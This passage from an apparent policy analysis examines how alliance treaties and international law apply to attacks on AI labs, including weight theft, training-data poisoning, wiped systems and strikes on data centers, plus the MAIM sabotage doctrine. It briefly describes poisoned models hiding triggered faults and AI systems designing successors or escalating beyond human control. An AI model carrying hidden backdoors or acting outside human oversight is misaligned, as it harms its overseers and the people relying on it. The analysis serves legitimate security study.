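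Reports of the damage again conflict. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) describes all three Yandex sites as destroyed or out of service. Antoniuk reports more precisely that two shut down completely and the third, in Kaluga, lost part of its infrastructure. Yandex has not disclosed whether the supercomputers survived. Satellite images show serious damage to the buildings but cannot show whether soot has ruined the chips. An unnamed source told the daily Kommersant that replacing equipment could take up to six months. Yandex said it was very difficult to give a timeline, and an internet freedom activist doubted that repairs were possible.

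Most of Yandex's main cloud services returned within days, so the lasting harm is probably to AI development. The Sberbank site was still under construction, so it cannot have caused any outages. The drone attack on Balakovo killed one person and damaged homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

Russia has a mutual defense treaty, the Collective Security Treaty, with Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Armenia, though Armenia has suspended its participation. The Yandex outages reached three of those countries. Russia is not known to have asked any of the five for help over its data centers. They would have had a good legal reason to refuse, since a state that has launched an invasion cannot claim self-defense against its victim's response. Ukraine has no mutual defense treaty. Its partners give it weapons and money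 under looser agreements, and some host its data. Amazon alone stores more than 15 petabytes for over 60 Ukrainian government bodies, outside Russia's usual range of targets.

That arrangement could eventually lead to a case that has not yet arisen under the treaties. UNIDIR warns that a country at war may be tempted to strike data centers in neutral states if its enemy depends on them. If a Russian missile hit a data center in Poland because Ukrainian military data was stored there, that would be an attack on NATO territory, whatever Russia said about the servers' contents.

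Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar interviewed by The Intercept, thinks a data center could be a lawful target in wartime if it was currently training a model that an army uses in its operations. Lawyers disagree about buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target, while the Red Cross would have the attacker weigh the harm to civilian servers inside it. Neither view permits bombing a data center to find out what it does, the reason Iranian state television gave for the March strikes.

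### What responses recur

| Episode | Damage | Who was blamed | Commitment available | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Websites disrupted for three weeks; about $1 million at one bank | Russia, without proof | NATO Articles 4 and 5 | Experts, a cyber policy, a research center |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 3,262 computers and 837 servers wiped; $41 million | North Korea, after 25 days | NATO Articles 4 and 5 | US sanctions and criminal charges |
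| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion worldwide | Russia, after almost eight months | NATO Articles 4 and 5 | Joint accusation, sanctions, charges |
| Albania, 2022 | Public services offline; later restored | Iran, after almost eight weeks | NATO Articles 4 and 5; Albania considered Article 5 | Broken relations, US sanctions, a US cyber team |
| Fires in Europe, since 2024 | 1,400 shops in Warsaw; three parcels ignited | Russia | NATO Articles 4 and 5 | Closed consulates, trials, EU sanctions, private US warnings |
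| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Control equipment at more than 30 sites; no power cut | Russia; agency disputed | NATO Articles 4 and 5 | Technical report, stricter law |
| Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | Bahrain region and one zone in the Emirates beyond recovery | Iran, openly | US–Bahrain agreement, Gulf Cooperation Council pact, French–Emirati agreement | None invoked; dispersal plans, defense agreements with Ukraine |
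| Ukrainian data centers, 2026 | At least six sites; 100,000 households disrupted | Russia, openly | No mutual defense treaty | Ukrainian strikes in return |
| Russian data centers, 2026 | Five sites, one unfinished | Ukraine, openly | Collective Security Treaty | None known under the treaty |

Allies have usually sent specialists within days or weeks and named the culprit once their governments were ready. They then responded with sanctions, expulsions or criminal charges against the individuals and agencies involved. The victim's government normally took the lead, and the United States did the most when its own companies or citizens were at risk. The states that responded with bombing were already fighting the country they bombed.

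Governments varied more in how quickly they attributed attacks than in how they responded. The United States accused North Korea of the Sony attack in under a month and still chose sanctions. Governments took almost eight months to attribute NotPetya and responded in much the same way. Uncertainty about the culprit therefore cannot fully explain the choice of response. The Sony, NotPetya and Albanian attacks also did no lasting physical damage, so a claim of armed attack would have been weak even on the first day.

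No government has yet asked its allies to treat a cyberattack as an armed attack, so nobody knows how they would answer. No hostile state has openly destroyed a company's data center in a NATO country or Japan in peacetime. NATO said in 2021 that it might judge several smaller operations by their combined effect, but no alliance has yet had to do this for operations against one target.

Alliances also have no precedent for the theft of a frontier model's weights. Intruders took a great deal from Sony, but the stolen material could embarrass the company and its staff, not give a rival state a military or economic advantage.

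### Does silence show what the law is?

An ally that did not want to help could cite this record to argue that if NotPetya did not trigger Article 5, wiping one company's storage cannot either, and that 19 years without an invocation show how governments read the treaty. The reply is that restraint is much better evidence of what governments thought wise than of what they thought the treaty allowed.

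The law gives that reply some support. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a failure to react can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. It applied a similar condition to silence about the meaning of a treaty. A state that has suffered an armed attack may keep quiet because it lacks proof, fears escalation or wants to protect its intelligence sources. Silence for any of those reasons doesn't show what the state thinks about the threshold.

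Albania's case best supports the view that allies have held back for policy reasons rather than legal ones. Albania would have had little reason to consider invoking Article 5 if it had thought that legally impossible, and Rama said he held back out of respect for his allies. Poland's decision not to request consultations over its energy sites was also clearly a policy choice, because Article 4 requires only that a member feel threatened.

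Obama said that the attack on Sony was not an act of war. That is a political phrase rather than a legal one, but an opponent would certainly quote it. Silence can also count against a victim in its own case, as El Salvador's delay did in *Nicaragua*, even if it does not change the general rule. A government that might want help after an attack on a lab would therefore be wise to say early, while its investigators are still at work, that the attack may have been an armed one.

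The reply also has a practical limit, because the past cases have shaped what officials expect even if they left the law unchanged. A diplomat asking for armed help for a lab whose computers had been wiped would have to explain why this company deserves it when Maersk and Merck did not get it. That would be easier to justify if the attack had ruined the cluster or killed staff, because none of the cyberattacks in the table is known to have done either.

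## What can allies do if the attack falls short of an armed attack?

Stealing model weights, corrupting training data or wiping a lab's systems would probably fall short of an armed attack, because these acts cause financial loss and delay but do not destroy equipment or kill anyone. The victim's allies could not respond with force. They could still consult, send technicians, name the culprit, impose sanctions and, on a disputed view, break some of their own legal duties toward the attacker. Harsher responses must meet stricter legal conditions, and the harshest are lawful only if the original intrusion was itself unlawful.

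### Consultation and technical help

A government can request consultations under NATO's Article 4 without proving who was responsible or that anyone broke the law. Poland requested them in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. Two days later NATO launched Eastern Sentry, which sent more fighter jets and air defenses to its eastern members.

After meeting about a hacked lab, the allies would probably send specialists. NATO has Cyber Rapid Reaction Teams, which it can send to a member once the Council approves, and a virtual support service that helps governments contain attacks, according to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*. Such help legally requires only the host government's consent, but in practice the lab must also agree, and a company whose model weights have just been stolen may not want foreign officials to have access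 to them.

Nearly all of NATO's cyber forces belong to its members. C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026) explains that when a NATO commander requests support for offensive cyber operations, individual allies decide case by case whether to provide it, and they plan and carry out the operation themselves.

Technical help may also depend on American companies. In early June 2026, the EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic said that later that month the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and a related model. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mythos 5 returned on 30 June, but only for approved American agencies and partner organizations.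 A European lab using such a tool to trace an intrusion could lose it partway through because of a decision by its own ally, the United States.

### Public blame, sanctions and criminal charges

Governments need no legal basis to publicly accuse another state. Slovenia's 2026 position on cyber operations separates political attribution from legal attribution. Political attribution is a policy judgment made with a stated degree of confidence, while legal attribution requires facts that tie the act to a state under the law of state responsibility. Allies can therefore join an accusation before they are sure enough to respond in ways that would otherwise be unlawful.

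Retorsion is the legal term for unfriendly but lawful responses, such as expelling diplomats. Denmark states that a government may respond this way even to conduct that breaks no rule. In the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, Norway suggests preferring retorsion when there is doubt about who is responsible. Most governments treat sanctions as retorsion, but an embargo that violates a trade agreement would need a stronger justification. The Czech Republic lists trade embargoes and financial sanctions among possible countermeasures.

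Slovenia also counts limiting another state's access to servers on Slovenian territory as retorsion. This could help after a theft of model weights, because a rival needs computing power to run the stolen model, and most of the world's supply is in the United States. Allies could bar companies that use the stolen model from their data centers without showing that the theft broke international law.

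Criminal charges rest on each country's domestic law. Kurosaki (2026) objects in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that sanctions and indictments punish the attacker after the fact and do not protect the asset. Allies that act in parallel under their own laws also make no joint finding that the intrusion was unlawful. The lack of a joint finding is a weakness only if the allies want to go further. Parallel action lets them respond even though they disagree about the law.

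### Countermeasures by the victim

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, which a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the harm. The Netherlands gives the example of a cyber operation to shut down networks that another state is using for an attack. France could also suspend a treaty obligation that it owes the attacker. According to CCDCOE and the Slovenian position, the main conditions are:

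- Another state must have committed a breach against the state that responds.
- The response must target that state and aim to bring it back into compliance. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
- It must be proportionate to the injury, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- The victim must normally first call on the other state to comply, and give notice of what it plans to do.

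Many governments would skip the notice in an emergency. The United Kingdom goes further and says it need not give notice when responding to a covert intrusion if notice would expose sensitive capabilities.

A government that acts against the wrong state itself breaches international law. International courts tend to require clear and convincing evidence of who was responsible, whereas Canada requires reasonable grounds. Finland notes that a victim should normally respond while the wrong continues but may identify the hacker only afterward. Denmark does not think a state must suffer actual harm before it responds, so a government might have grounds to act even if a lab in its country stopped the intruder in time.

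After a theft of weights, the intrusion is over but the thief may still owe reparation. France could demand that the thief delete its copies and pay compensation, and take countermeasures until it did. Nobody could check that every copy was gone, so it would be hard to know when to end the countermeasures. French hackers could try to delete the copies themselves, but the deletion would be difficult to reverse and would miss any copy on an offline machine.

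Governments have described this right many times. By mid-2025, however, no state had publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, according to Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, though some may have done so in secret.

### May allies take countermeasures too?

In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, told a NATO cyber conference in Tallinn that states which "are not directly injured may apply countermeasures" in support of a victim. She argued that states should be able to respond together when diplomacy is not enough and no state has a right to use force. Delerue reads her speech as a call to change the law. In 2021 Estonia went further and wrote that responses, including countermeasures, "can be either individual or collective".

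France rejected collective countermeasures in September 2019, writing that they "are not authorised", and repeated this in 2021. Canada considered them in 2022 but did not find enough state practice, or enough governments that regard them as lawful, to conclude that international law permits them.

By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, but only 11 had addressed countermeasures by states that are not injured. Delerue finds that several of the 11 confuse acting because the victim asked for help with acting because the attacker broke a duty owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression. The table sorts the 11 states with that distinction in mind.

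| View | States | Effect after a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Allies may act at the victim's request | Estonia (2021), Costa Rica (2023), Ireland (2023, in limited circumstances) | Allies could act if the theft was a breach |
| Open to the idea | New Zealand (2020) | Possibly the same |
| States may act against breaches of duties owed to all | Poland (2022), Austria (2024), Colombia (2025) | Almost none |
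| Unclear or unsettled | United Kingdom (2022), Denmark (2023) | Unclear |
| Not allowed at present | France (2019), Canada (2022) | None |

Poland, Austria and Colombia would be little help to a lab, because Austria notes that cyber activities would rarely breach a duty owed to all states. Even for grave breaches of that kind, Chatham House says the right to take countermeasures is unsettled, and the journal article *Third-Party Countermeasures* finds little progress toward establishing it despite the growing use of sanctions. Estonia is therefore the only NATO member on the list that clearly accepts countermeasures at a victim's request.

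The dispute was no closer to resolution in 2026. Slovenia described individual countermeasures in detail that year but did not mention collective ones. After that year's Tallinn conference, the Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* still listed the law on allies acting together in cyberspace among the field's less settled questions.

Supporters of collective countermeasures argue mainly that a right to respond is little use to a government without skilled hackers. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a hypothetical case for lawyers, a middle-income country wants its allies to blame the attacker jointly, freeze assets and take countermeasures. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) observe that technologically advanced countries such as France and Canada object, while past victims tend to be in favor. Estonia, Ireland and Costa Rica, which all suffered serious attacks, fit this pattern. But a criminal gang,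 Conti, carried out the attacks on Ireland's health service in 2021 and Costa Rica's government in 2022. Countermeasures are available only against states, so a collective right would not have helped either country unless that country could connect the gang to a government.

Supporters of collective countermeasures also point out that allies may go to war over a grave attack but may not disable a server over a lesser one. Opponents can reply that the UN Charter expressly provides for collective self-defense, allows it only after a grave attack and requires a report to the Security Council, while countermeasures have no such safeguards. James Crawford, who led the UN's work on state responsibility, associated them with "power politics and gunboat diplomacy". Brazil adds that a hacker can disguise an attack as someone else's, and if many states respond at once, more of them may target the wrong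 country.

The *Nicaragua* judgment supports the opponents. The International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified countermeasures only by the victims, not by the United States. Delerue suggests the outcome might have been different if the United States had not used force and the victims had asked for its help. But the judges rejected countermeasures by a third state in general, and "particularly" those involving force, which suggests they did not think force was the only problem.

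An ally can more safely help the victim take its own countermeasures. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, considers such help lawful as long as it does not itself break international law. Canada also accepts assistance at the victim's request if the victim alone decides on the response. The United States could therefore give France intelligence about the attacker's servers so that French officers could shut them down.

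The option works less well for a country with no such officers. CSIS's *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence* proposes a European group for cyber operations because it considers neither NATO nor the EU equipped for the task. The option would also limit this group, which CSIS would place under the European Intervention Initiative or something like it. France launched that initiative and reads the law as allowing only the injured member to take the countermeasures.

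### Was the intrusion unlawful in the first place?

Neither the victim nor its allies have a right to take countermeasures unless the attacking state has first breached international law. If an intrusion is neither a use of force nor an attempt to coerce the government, the most likely breach is a violation of the country's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory. States hold three positions on when hacking violates sovereignty.

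France and the 55-member African Union consider any unauthorized access to computers on a state's territory a breach of its sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan and most Western governments require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with functions that belong to government. The United Kingdom does not accept that a rule against breaching sovereignty in cyberspace exists yet, and the United States has avoided taking a position.

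Kurosaki, a Japanese law professor who chairs a study group for Japan's defense ministry, argued in July 2026 that stealing model weights breaches international law only under the French and African position. Copying weights causes no damage or loss of function, because the lab still works. The United Kingdom relies instead on the rule against intervention, which requires coercion, and the theft does not force the government to change any decision. Without a breach, the victim state can only use retorsion or plead necessity.

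His argument about training data is similar but more complicated. A corrupted model may behave normally until something triggers the hidden fault. It is arguably impaired from the start, but nobody can prove this until the fault appears, perhaps years later. The attacker also isn't forcing the government to do anything. France and the African Union treat the unauthorized access itself as the breach, so their approach would protect the lab from the moment of intrusion.

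| Case | Any unauthorized access is a breach | Only harmful effects are | No such rule yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theft of weights | Yes | Usually not | No |
| 2. Corruption of training data | Yes, if the attacker entered the lab's systems | Disputed until the model fails | No |
| 3. Wiped or disabled systems | Yes | Yes, because the systems stopped working | Only if it coerced the government |

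Kurosaki is right about theft, but the strict rule covers less than he suggests. He cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the data sets behind major models for as little as $60. An attacker who changes public material that the lab later collects never enters the lab's systems. It is also hard to call an employee an unauthorized intruder if a foreign service pays him to copy files he may lawfully open.

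### Is the law moving toward the strictest view?

Kurosaki also claims that customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding, appears to be moving toward treating any unauthorized access as a breach. His best evidence is the African Union's common position and a 2024 paper in which Austria extended the rule to industrial espionage. He adds that governments that now treat AI as a strategic asset have more reason to want this protection.

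The evidence from NATO points the other way. Slovenia wrote in 2026 that a violation depends on an activity's "nature and impact", and listed much the same harms as the Tallinn Manual. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, Kasper and Veersalu's survey of allied positions finds that most allies would treat substantial harm as a breach, but not negligible effects, and would decide the cases in between one at a time.

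State practice also counts against Kurosaki. Governments still steal secrets, and victims seldom call the theft itself unlawful. After hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US personnel office in 2015, a former head of the CIA and NSA called it "honorable espionage work". He replies that breaking a rule doesn't erase it as long as the culprit denies the act instead of claiming a right to it. But governments have other reasons to deny spying, so a denial is weak evidence that they accept a rule against it.

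He thinks the United States can no longer dismiss such thefts because it put export controls on advanced model weights in January 2025. But it rescinded that rule in May 2025, and an export control shows only that a government wants to keep something, not that it thinks foreign espionage is illegal. He also reads the June 2026 executive order as protecting AI systems as critical infrastructure, but the order did not give labs that status. His claim is plausible for Africa and a few European states, but a government with a lab to protect cannot yet rely on it.

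Slovenia says that intrusions affecting data or services "essential for governmental functions" may violate sovereignty, and that private ownership makes no difference. If ministries depended on a lab's model, the host government could use this view to argue that corrupting the model violated its sovereignty, even if no equipment was damaged.

### Measures that do not depend on an armed attack

Japan's parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defense" in May 2025. The police may enter and disable a server used in a serious attack, normally after an independent commission approves. The Self-Defense Forces can join them when a sophisticated attack appears to have foreign state backing. The government may also analyze traffic data, though not the content of messages, and operators of critical infrastructure must report intrusions.

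Kurosaki writes that Japan relies for this on the freedom that the effects-based position leaves it. That freedom covers entering a foreign server and looking around, but disabling the server causes a loss of functionality, which on Japan's own view would be a breach unless something excused it. It might be excused as a countermeasure, but a countermeasure may target only the responsible state, and hackers often work through machines in countries that had no part in the attack. Japan would then need the other country's consent or a plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to avert it. Slovenia's examples of essential interests are the electricity grid, food and water, and it would be hard to add a commercial model's weights to that list.

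Article 3 requires NATO members to build up their capacity to resist attack, even in peacetime. During the Cold War, governments owned much of the infrastructure this depends on, such as railways, ports and power grids, but they now rely more on companies, according to NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3*. The Atlantic Council reports that the allies' Cyber Defence Pledge, updated in 2026, now requires security assessments in every critical infrastructure sector and notice of incidents within 24 hours. An AI lab outside those sectors could go unassessed.

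Offline backups and close monitoring of outgoing traffic could help a lab more than any response after an attack, and neither requires the government to name the attacker or agree with its allies about sovereignty.

### Three labs, three legal positions

If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights in Paris, France would consider the intrusion a breach of international law and could take countermeasures. It could hardly ask Estonia to take countermeasures on its behalf, because it has publicly said that this is unlawful. It could still ask for American intelligence and tools, and for sanctions on companies that used the model.

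If the same service entered a Tokyo lab and corrupted its training data, Japan would struggle to show a breach until the model failed. It could request consultations under Article IV of its treaty with the United States, get help checking the data, and warn other labs that had used the same data. Japan's active cyber defense powers would help mainly if it detected the intruder in time.

Wiping a London lab's systems does the most visible harm of the three, and most allies would call it a breach of sovereignty. The United Kingdom would be in the most awkward legal position, because it has said that no such rule yet exists for cyber operations. It would have to argue that the attack was coercive, for example because it shut down services the government needed or came with a demand. Otherwise the attacker could quote British statements in its own defense. The United Kingdom could still accept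 American technicians and impose sanctions with its allies. It could also change its legal position, but it would then have to accept the same limits on its own spies.

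## Why might a patron invoke the treaty for a lab, or decline to?

After saboteurs damage a lab, the host government can ask its patron for help, and the patron has considerable freedom in how it responds. It would have to do something about a missile strike, but not about a theft of model weights. In the contested cases, where hackers have ruined a cluster or hired agents have burned one down, an American president could in good faith call it an armed attack or decline to. American officials would have more room than most to call it one, because the United States holds that any unlawful use of force permits self-defense. Their decision would therefore depend mainly on what they thought the country stood to gain or lose.

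### Reasons to act

The most ambitious argument for invoking the treaty is that advanced AI might give great power to whoever has it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they think a state with sole access to artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks) could probably dominate its rivals completely. They expect such a state to develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and think it might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a patron has as much reason to defend a leading lab as a missile base.

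Others doubt that AI would change the balance of power so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent systems to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, but a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, calls this uncertain because nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also doubts that superintelligence would easily overcome them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the think tank CNAS by former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes argues that the first country to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

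The argument is weaker still for most allies' labs, because it applies to the lab closest to superintelligence, and the largest clusters belong to American companies. Wrecking Mistral's cluster would hurt France badly but wouldn't decide a contest between Washington and Beijing. The argument fits an OpenAI site in Norway or Japan better. It could even give a patron a reason not to defend an ally's lab. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a country let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned", since they too would suffer if nobody could control the result. A patron with that worry might be relieved if an attack stopped the project.

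A patron might also invoke the treaty to protect its credibility. A threat deters only if the other side believes that the country making it can carry it out and is willing to do so despite the harm to itself, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives its author's view, not the institute's. Few governments doubt American military capability, but many are unsure how much a president would risk. If the United States did nothing after a foreign state ruined a computing cluster in Osaka, Poland and South Korea might wonder what other attacks it would ignore. Ignoring an attack in the United Arab Emirates would damage its credibility less, because it has promised less there.

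A patron can also lose credibility by invoking a treaty carelessly. If a president declared the wiping of a lab's storage an armed attack and then sent only a team of technicians, adversaries would learn that the declaration meant little.

The third reason is to prevent the next attack. The MIRI essay warns of "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. The warning concerns states that edge toward forbidden AI research, but a campaign of sabotage could work the same way. In the war games the essay describes, which the author admits are a limited sample, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. A patron might want to respond early, before its rival came to see such sabotage as free of risk.

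### Reasons to hold back

A patron might decline to invoke the treaty because the attacker may have nuclear weapons. Just Security notes that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people planned them carefully and stayed in charge of them. A president who answered a hack with missiles would give up the restraint that has so far kept hacking separate from war. Just Security also worries that autonomous AI agents could remove this human control and even cause a nuclear escalation that nobody intended. A patron might also hesitate because no government may have ordered the intrusion it wants to punish. Escalation is less dangerous when the attacker has no nuclear weapons.

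Doubtful proof matters more to a patron such as the United States than to its allies, because the patron would probably do most of the fighting. If the host government blamed the wrong country, American forces would be the ones bombing it. Washington would therefore want to see the evidence itself, and the lab might object to handing over its logs.

Because there is no agreed threshold, the first government to act would help set one. The United States has defense commitments to dozens of countries. If it used force over a ruined cluster in France, Japan could expect the same for a chip factory and Poland for a heating plant. Officials might refuse a French request, even if they thought it was justified, to avoid later requests from other allies.

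Finally, the patron may want to use the same methods itself. Stokes recommends that Washington prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Corn and Jensen, the law professors who argued that corrupting Chinese training data would probably not be a use of force, were also asking what the United States could lawfully do. A rule that made theft or data corruption an armed attack would give China a right to use force in self-defense whenever it caught American hackers doing either. The United States is therefore more likely to support a broad rule on physical destruction than one on stolen or altered files.

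### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea that rivals might sabotage each other's AI projects as a matter of policy got a name in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

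1. If one state alone had superintelligence, it could dominate the others. If it lost control of the system, it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would disable the project before it was finished.
3. They could do so fairly easily. Training needs data centers that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most labs have weak security, and few companies can supply the best chips.
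4. Each state, knowing this, has a reason not to race for sole control and to accept inspections that would reassure its rivals.

Under MAIM, a state acts against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas under the nuclear doctrine it retaliates after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a government may hold back out of fear of sabotage even if it could never prove who did it. Allies, however, cannot lawfully use force until they know whom to use it against.

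MAIM includes an escalation ladder. A state would start with espionage, then secretly degrade a rival's training runs, then carry out open cyberattacks, and then strike data centers with missiles or bombs. Beyond that are broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The steps are meant to give the rival a chance to back down at each stage.

The rungs of this ladder closely match the six cases. Espionage includes stealing weights, secret degradation includes corrupting training data, and an open cyberattack could wipe a lab's systems or ruin its cluster. Under MAIM, all of these are ordinary moves between rivals, but a victim would want its allies to call the most destructive ones armed attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja even write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defense.

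If the saboteur is lawfully defending itself, the victim has no right of self-defense in return, and its allies have no right to join in. Under the UN Charter as most governments read it today, the saboteur's claim of self-defense would fail, because training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect efforts to disrupt such projects to become more accepted as security officials come to understand the stakes. If that happened, an ally's request for help could fail even if the damage was enormous.

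The reasoning applies only to attacks on a lab that is part of a bid for sole control of superintelligence. Mistral, a French lab that trails the leaders, is not part of one, so a state that wrecked its cluster could hardly claim to have saved itself from French domination. A state that wrecked an American company's largest cluster, including one in an allied country, might claim to have saved itself from American domination.

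### The critics and the reply

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND research institute, and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). They also doubt that it would work. A state that halts its program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would from the sabotage itself, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage never comes. A government that misread a rival's progress might also strike too early and start a war over a project that posed no danger.

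Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. They argue that even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protecting itself, and that if it brushed off warnings and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions to its rivals. They accept that bad intelligence could lead to a premature strike but blame the race itself, which would tempt states to strike even if no one had proposed MAIM. This answers only part of the objection. The talks and inspections they propose might prevent mistakes, but a policy of early sabotage also gives governments more occasions to make them.

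MAIM's example of a red line, the point at which rivals would act, is fully automated AI research. The MIRI essay argues that this comes too late, leaving little time to respond, and is hard for foreign spies to detect because AI takes over research work gradually. It adds that sabotage might not stop a project, because developers watch training closely and can return to a version they saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay argues that if sabotage only delays a rival, a government would have to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project, which is far more dangerous.

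In reply to other critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not require precise red lines, and that rivals can clarify vague ones through continuing talks. They hope to delay the most dangerous projects only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable and easier to verify.

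If the MIRI author is right that labs recover from sabotage, their governments have a weaker claim of armed attack, because a lab that restores its model from a saved copy has suffered less lasting harm. The saboteur also has a reason to attack again. An alliance could then face a long series of attacks, each too small to trigger the treaty, and would have to decide whether to treat them together as one armed attack.

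In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND's center on AGI and geopolitics, Michael Mazarr wants to avoid threats of preventive war altogether. He proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals, and resilience. Allies could help with resilience without naming an enemy, for example by storing backup copies of one another's models.

### Why a state might prefer cyber sabotage

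In a CNAS report published on 27 August 2026, Stokes considers what Washington and Beijing would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how they might step in to keep China from building it. News coverage, such as Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), focused on the possibility of bombing.

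Stokes's comparison of methods matters more for alliances. In his scenario, a "laggard state" whose rival reached AGI first could try to sabotage the rival's systems by infiltrating its facilities or by hacking. "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation," he writes, as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. His reason, as paraphrased in the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* (Dir.bg), is that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct below the threshold of war. He calls missiles and bombs the last and most dangerous option.

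Stokes writes about American choices, but a Chinese or Russian planner could reason the same way about a lab in Tokyo or Paris. The planner would prefer the method least likely to count as an armed attack, and defense treaties do little to deter that method. If allies convincingly promised to respond to missiles but said little about hacking, they could expect more hacking.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, published in the state-run Global Times, objected to the talk of bombing. It called the report "highly inflammatory", pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers, and warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or chip plants could be labeled a "strategic threat". This is a newspaper's opinion, not a legal position, but a Japanese diplomat could quote it if Chinese saboteurs damaged a lab in Osaka.

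### A deterrence sum

A rough calculation shows why covert sabotage is much harder to deter than a missile strike. Allies will respond with force only if investigators identify the state responsible, the allies judge the act an armed attack, and they then decide to use force. The chance of a forceful response is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures below are invented.

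| Scenario | State identified | Judged an armed attack | Allies then act | Chance of forceful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 0.6 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Covert sabotage, better investigators | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Covert sabotage, clearer public commitment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Covert sabotage, both improvements | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

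The second factor, the chance that allies judge the act an armed attack, could rise by far the most. Even if investigators always found the culprit, the estimate for covert sabotage would rise only from 3 to 5 percent. A clearer public commitment would mainly affect the second factor, because allies that had already said what damage they would treat as an armed attack would find it harder to deny afterward that such damage qualified. It would not help investigators find the culprit.

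A clearer commitment might, however, lower the third factor. Without a commitment, governments that don't want to fight can avoid acting by finding that no armed attack took place. A commitment would push some of them to accept that an attack had taken place, but they would still be reluctant to act. If the third factor fell from 0.5 to 0.3, a clearer commitment alone would raise the chance to about 7 percent instead of 12.

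Next, suppose that wrecking a lab is worth $500 million to the attacker. Self-defense must be proportionate, so suppose the allies' response would cost the attacker $2 billion. The expected cost of a missile strike is 0.6 × $2 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is more than the attack is worth. The expected cost of covert sabotage is only $60 million. A clearer commitment raises this to $240 million, and adding better investigators raises it to $360 million, which is still too little to deter the attacker.

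The chance of a response would have to reach 25 percent before the attacker could expect to lose as much as it gained. If investigators identified the attacker 90 percent of the time and allies acted half the time, the allies would need to judge the sabotage an armed attack in about 56 percent of cases. That rate is conceivable for a ruined cluster but not for stolen weights, because no government's published position treats such theft as an armed attack.

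The calculation leaves out the responses that attackers have faced, such as sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges. These would hurt an attacker less than a military strike but are much more likely, so they may do more to deter covert sabotage. It also assumes that the attacker estimates the odds correctly, but deterrence depends on the attacker's own guess. A government that had watched allies respond to NotPetya with sanctions might put the chance of force well below 3 percent.

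### Should allies name AI labs?

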